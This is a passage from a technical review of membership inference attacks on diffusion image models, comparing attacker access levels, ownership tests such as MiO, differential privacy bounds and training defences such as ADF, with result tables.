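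Do and Alabi name hosted services as the target, where an attacker may have to pay for each query or stay under a rate limit, so they stress that DIME works with two queries. Rao and colleagues consider grey-box access realistic for models like Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser, encoder and noise schedule are public. They say no grey-box attack applies directly to a service that hides the denoiser's output and doesn't let the customer set the noise level. They present SimA mainly as an auditing tool for developers, and treat its results as a lower bound on what a released model leaks.

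Rao and colleagues make the stronger argument. A company that wants to offer inpainting can run the whole procedure itself and return the finished picture. It also has a reason to withhold raw noise predictions, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. Researchers who need the predictions can download an open model instead.

Joseph and Hoshen go further and call the distinction between grey-box and white-box "often methodological". They say attacks that query intermediate denoising states generally assume that the attacker is running the model locally and wants to avoid the computation that gradients require. That assumption holds for any model with public weights. Someone who can send Stable Diffusion's denoiser an arbitrary noisy image has its weights, and could also compute gradients. For these models, "grey-box" describes what the attack computes and is little guide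 to what the attacker can do.

The reduction in computation can be large, since collecting the gradients for GSA may take hours. But very small query budgets matter less when the attacker owns the hardware. An artist checking 50 paintings on their own computer can easily run 31 queries per painting instead of two. The difference matters more to an auditor checking millions of images.

The distinction reflects a real difference in access when the tester does not control the computer running the model. A hospital could let outside researchers query a denoiser on its server without giving them the model file, and a developer could do the same for an auditor. These cases are plausible, but they require the owner's cooperation, so the tester would be an invited auditor rather than an attacker.

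### What each party can do

An ordinary customer can run only attacks that use finished images, and only if the service provides the necessary controls. Anyone who downloads an open model can run any attack in the table if they have the extras it needs, but they usually lack the list of training images. An institution that receives a model from a partner is in the same position. Hu and Pang base their loss attack on this case, in which institutions share a generative model with collaborators to avoid sharing the original data. The collaborator then has full access to a model that may have been trained on data from a small number of patients, and models with such small training sets are the easiest to attack.

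The developer has the weights, earlier checkpoints, captions and normally the training images, so they can look up whether an image was in the training set. They would run a membership attack to find out how much an outsider could learn. The test should therefore include the strongest attack possible with the access outsiders would have after release.

If an auditor inside the company or a court-appointed expert has a mandate that includes the training data, searching it is a more direct way to find out whether an image was used than any attack. An attack becomes useful when the records are missing, incomplete or disputed, as they may be for a web collection with dead links. An expert who has the weights but not the data has similar access to someone who has downloaded an open model, although the company might also provide earlier checkpoints and captions.

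### Membership tests as evidence

A developer trying to convince a regulator that a model is anonymous wants a membership inference attack to fail, while an artist suing the developer wants it to succeed.

One failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a different attack might work. For example, Guo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with added noise to protect the training images. The threshold version of SecMI had an AUC of only 0.563 against it, while GSA had an AUC of 0.745. A developer who submitted only the SecMI result would have made the model look much safer than it was. If the weights are going to be public, a regulator should also ask for gradient attacks such as GSA.

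Zhang and colleagues object that even when an attack succeeds, its false-positive rate for a particular picture is unknown. Do and Alabi mention litigation over generated images, but a plaintiff who finds a recognisable copy of their work in a model's output doesn't need a membership test.

*Membership is Ownership* proposes a test for a different kind of dispute, in which a company accuses somebody of stealing its model. The method, called MiO, relies on a secret set of training images and gives the court the weights of both the owner's model and the suspect one. The test works as follows:

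1. As in the quantile regression of Tang and colleagues, the verifier trains an ensemble, here of 50 networks, to give every image its own threshold. Only 0.1% of non-members should fall below it.
2. The verifier scores each secret image on the suspect model at 50 random noise levels and counts how many fall below their thresholds. The count must be so high that an unrelated model would reach it less than once in a million tests.
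3. The verifier checks that the owner's model reconstructs the secret images much better than public reference models do.

The court has the weights under the threat model, but the scoring uses only noise predictions. With 5,000 secret images, scoring takes 250,000 queries to the suspect model, or about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Training the ensemble takes about 100 hours on the same hardware, but the verifier can reuse it.

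On CIFAR-10, the attack had an AUC of 0.982 on the owner's model and at least 0.976 after the thief had fine-tuned the model or added noise to its weights. When the thief instead trained a new model on 50,000 pictures generated by the stolen one, the AUC fell to 0.492, and the test did not identify the new model as a copy.

The claim of one error in a million also depends on the thresholds being accurate for models unrelated to the owner's. With 5,000 secret images and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the verifier expects five false alarms, and 20 are enough for an accusation. If the true rate for an unrelated model were 0.4%, it would produce 20 on average, so the verifier would accuse an innocent developer about half the time. This could happen if the model simply denoises better than the owner's. The comparison with reference models wouldn't prevent the error, because it doesn't involve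 the suspect model. *Membership is Ownership* acknowledges that the calculation requires the per-image rate to be correct. A court should therefore ask to see the same test run on several strong, unrelated models.

### Closing the interface

A company can stop grey-box attacks by returning only finished images. It can also make some black-box attacks harder, for instance by refusing custom starting noise or by using a high, fixed noise level for variations of an uploaded image. These measures don't require retraining or affect images made from ordinary prompts.

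The protection lasts only as long as the company keeps control of the weights. It does nothing for a model that is already public, or for one that a hospital has sent to its partners. The information also stays in the model, where a thief, an employee or someone with a better black-box attack may still find it. Withholding the weights makes the model harder for everyone to check, including an artist with a legitimate complaint.

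Changing the training reduces what the model retains, so the protection remains after release. But the change must be made before or during training, and it usually takes extra time or lowers image quality.

### Differential privacy: a limit on every attack

Differential privacy is the only defence discussed here that comes with a guarantee against all attacks. Consider two training sets that differ by one image, x. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

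P(the model is in S, trained with x) ≤ e^ε · P(the model is in S, trained without x) + δ

The same holds with the two training sets swapped. When ε is small, adding one image hardly changes which models are likely to result. δ is an allowance for failure, usually far below 1%.

Do and Alabi derive the consequence for membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which a given attack would flag x as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR and the one on the right its FPR, so

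TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The limit is the same whether the attacker sees only images or has the weights, because the definition covers the trained model and anything computed from it. The FPR here is the chance that a model trained without the picture would lead to an accusation, the rate that Zhang and colleagues say a judge would need.

Do and Alabi tested this by training four models on the same 1,000 CelebA faces for 500 passes. They trained one normally and three with differential privacy at δ = 0.00001, then ran the loss attack, PIA, SecMI, SimA and DIME on each model.

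| ε | Highest TPR the guarantee allows at 1% FPR | Highest TPR of the five attacks at 1% FPR | Range of AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0.500–0.521 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.4% | 0.481–0.518 |
| 10 | No useful limit | 1.4% | 0.483–0.529 |
| No privacy | No limit | 22.4% | 0.754–0.869 |

At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the guarantee only begins to restrict an attack at false-positive rates below about 1 in 22,000. Yet the attacks did no better against this model than against the one with ε = 1. One reason is that the guarantee must cover the worst case, including an attacker who knows every other training image. The test also used only 500 members and 500 non-members, which gives an AUC a standard error of about 0.018, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed at any of the three settings.

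The guarantee also covers only one image at a time. If ten photographs of the same person are in the training set, the effective ε for that person is ten times higher, so a model with ε = 1 guarantees them only ε = 10. Do and Alabi accounted for this in their test by putting all of a person's photographs on the same side of the split.

### What differential privacy costs

The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each image's gradient and adds random noise to the gradients before each weight update. This noise can ruin the model. When Hu and Pang used DP-SGD to train the model of Ho and colleagues on 1,000 faces with ε = 19.62, its FID rose from 57.9 to 393.9 (lower is better). The loss attack became much weaker and identified at most 15% of members at a 10% FPR, but an ε of almost 20 gives practically no formal guarantee of privacy. Duan and colleagues also tried DP-SGD, and their model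 failed to learn at all.

These results suggest another explanation for the near-chance scores in Do and Alabi's test. A model that has learned very little about its training images leaks little about them at any ε. To judge the defence, a developer needs both image quality and attack results for the same model.

Protecting the training images should reduce image quality less when there is more training data, because each image then contributes a smaller share of what the model learns and less noise is needed to hide it. A hospital with a few hundred scans is in the worst position, because its patients are the easiest to identify and protecting them reduces image quality the most.

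### Cheaper changes to training

Random changes to the training images are the simplest alternative. Duan and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10. For some of these models, the ASR they print is higher than the AUC, so they probably swapped the two columns. If so, the threshold version of SecMI had an AUC of 0.964 against the model trained without random changes and 0.881 against the one trained with the usual horizontal flips. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each picture, barely lowered this AUC, to 0.961, and the neural version of SecMI did slightly better against the model trained with Cutout than against the one trained without changes.

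RandAugment, a stronger set of random changes, brought SecMI down to 0.533 or 0.530, but the model produced distorted pictures, so the result is little evidence of whether the defence is usable. When Duan and colleagues used L2 regularization, a common penalty on large weights, their model generated meaningless images. They also found that keeping a running average of the weights, a standard way to improve image quality, makes the model leak somewhat more.

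Guo and colleagues argue that such methods weaken the whole training process when they should target the noise levels where the model memorizes most. Their own method, Adaptive Diffusion Freezing (ADF), keeps some images out of training at some noise levels:

1. Divide the training images into ten subsets.
2. Train normally for five passes and record how much the loss on each subset falls at each noise level. A large fall counts as a sign of memorization.
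3. At every noise level, choose three of the ten subsets to leave out. Subsets whose loss fell further are more likely to be chosen.
4. Train the model. Whenever the program draws an image at a noise level where its subset is excluded, it ignores that image.

Guo and colleagues compared ADF with other defences on a model trained on half of CIFAR-10. They set the strength of the adjustable defences (L2, DP-SGD and ADF) to keep the FID close to that of the undefended model.

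| Defence | FID | SecMI, AUC | GSA, AUC | GSA, TPR at 1% FPR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 0.737 | 0.858 | 23.9% | 1× |
| Cutout | 29.1 | 0.665 | 0.635 | 2.1% | 1.01× |
| L2 regularization | 27.2 | 0.521 | 0.559 | 1.4% | 1.01× |
| DP-SGD | 22.1 | 0.563 | 0.745 | 9.1% | 2.54× |
| Distillation | 55.2 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 1.3% | 4.43× |
| ADF | 17.7 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 3.4% | 2.41× |

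ADF was the only defence that didn't worsen the pictures, and it weakened both attacks considerably. L2 regularization and distillation protected the training images better but reduced picture quality. Distillation here means training a second model on pictures generated by the first, after removing those that look too much like real training images. The second model never sees the original images, which is why distillation works as a defence and also why a thief can use it to escape MiO.

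The DP-SGD model kept most of its image quality only because its privacy guarantee was weak. GSA identified 2.9% of the model's training images at 0.1% FPR, which by the inequality above is possible only if ε is at least about 3.4.

It isn't clear why ADF works as well as it does. The method excludes the same share of subsets at every noise level, so it can only choose which subsets to exclude, not exclude more images where the model memorizes most. Random subsets of 2,500 images should be very similar on average. Guo and colleagues compared ADF with a version that randomly leaves out the same share of noise levels for each image. GSA was less successful against ADF, at nearly the same image quality. This suggests that the choice of subsets helps, but the comparison covers only one dataset and one attack.

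Protection also varied between experiments. When Guo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with different random subsets, SecMI's average AUC was 0.614, against 0.553 in the main comparison. On a version of Stable Diffusion 3 fine-tuned on MS-COCO, SecMI was already close to guessing without any defence, and the defence lowered GSA's AUC only from 0.682 to 0.653.

An attacker who knows which images ADF excluded at which noise levels can concentrate on the remaining levels. Guo and colleagues tried this with GSA, and the attack improved but still did worse than on the undefended model. But they didn't prove a limit that would apply to other attacks. Lian and colleagues had already found a defence that left SecMI little better than guessing but hardly affected Noise as a Probe. ADF therefore needs testing against attacks that work differently from SecMI and GSA, such as DIME and temporal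 self-calibration.
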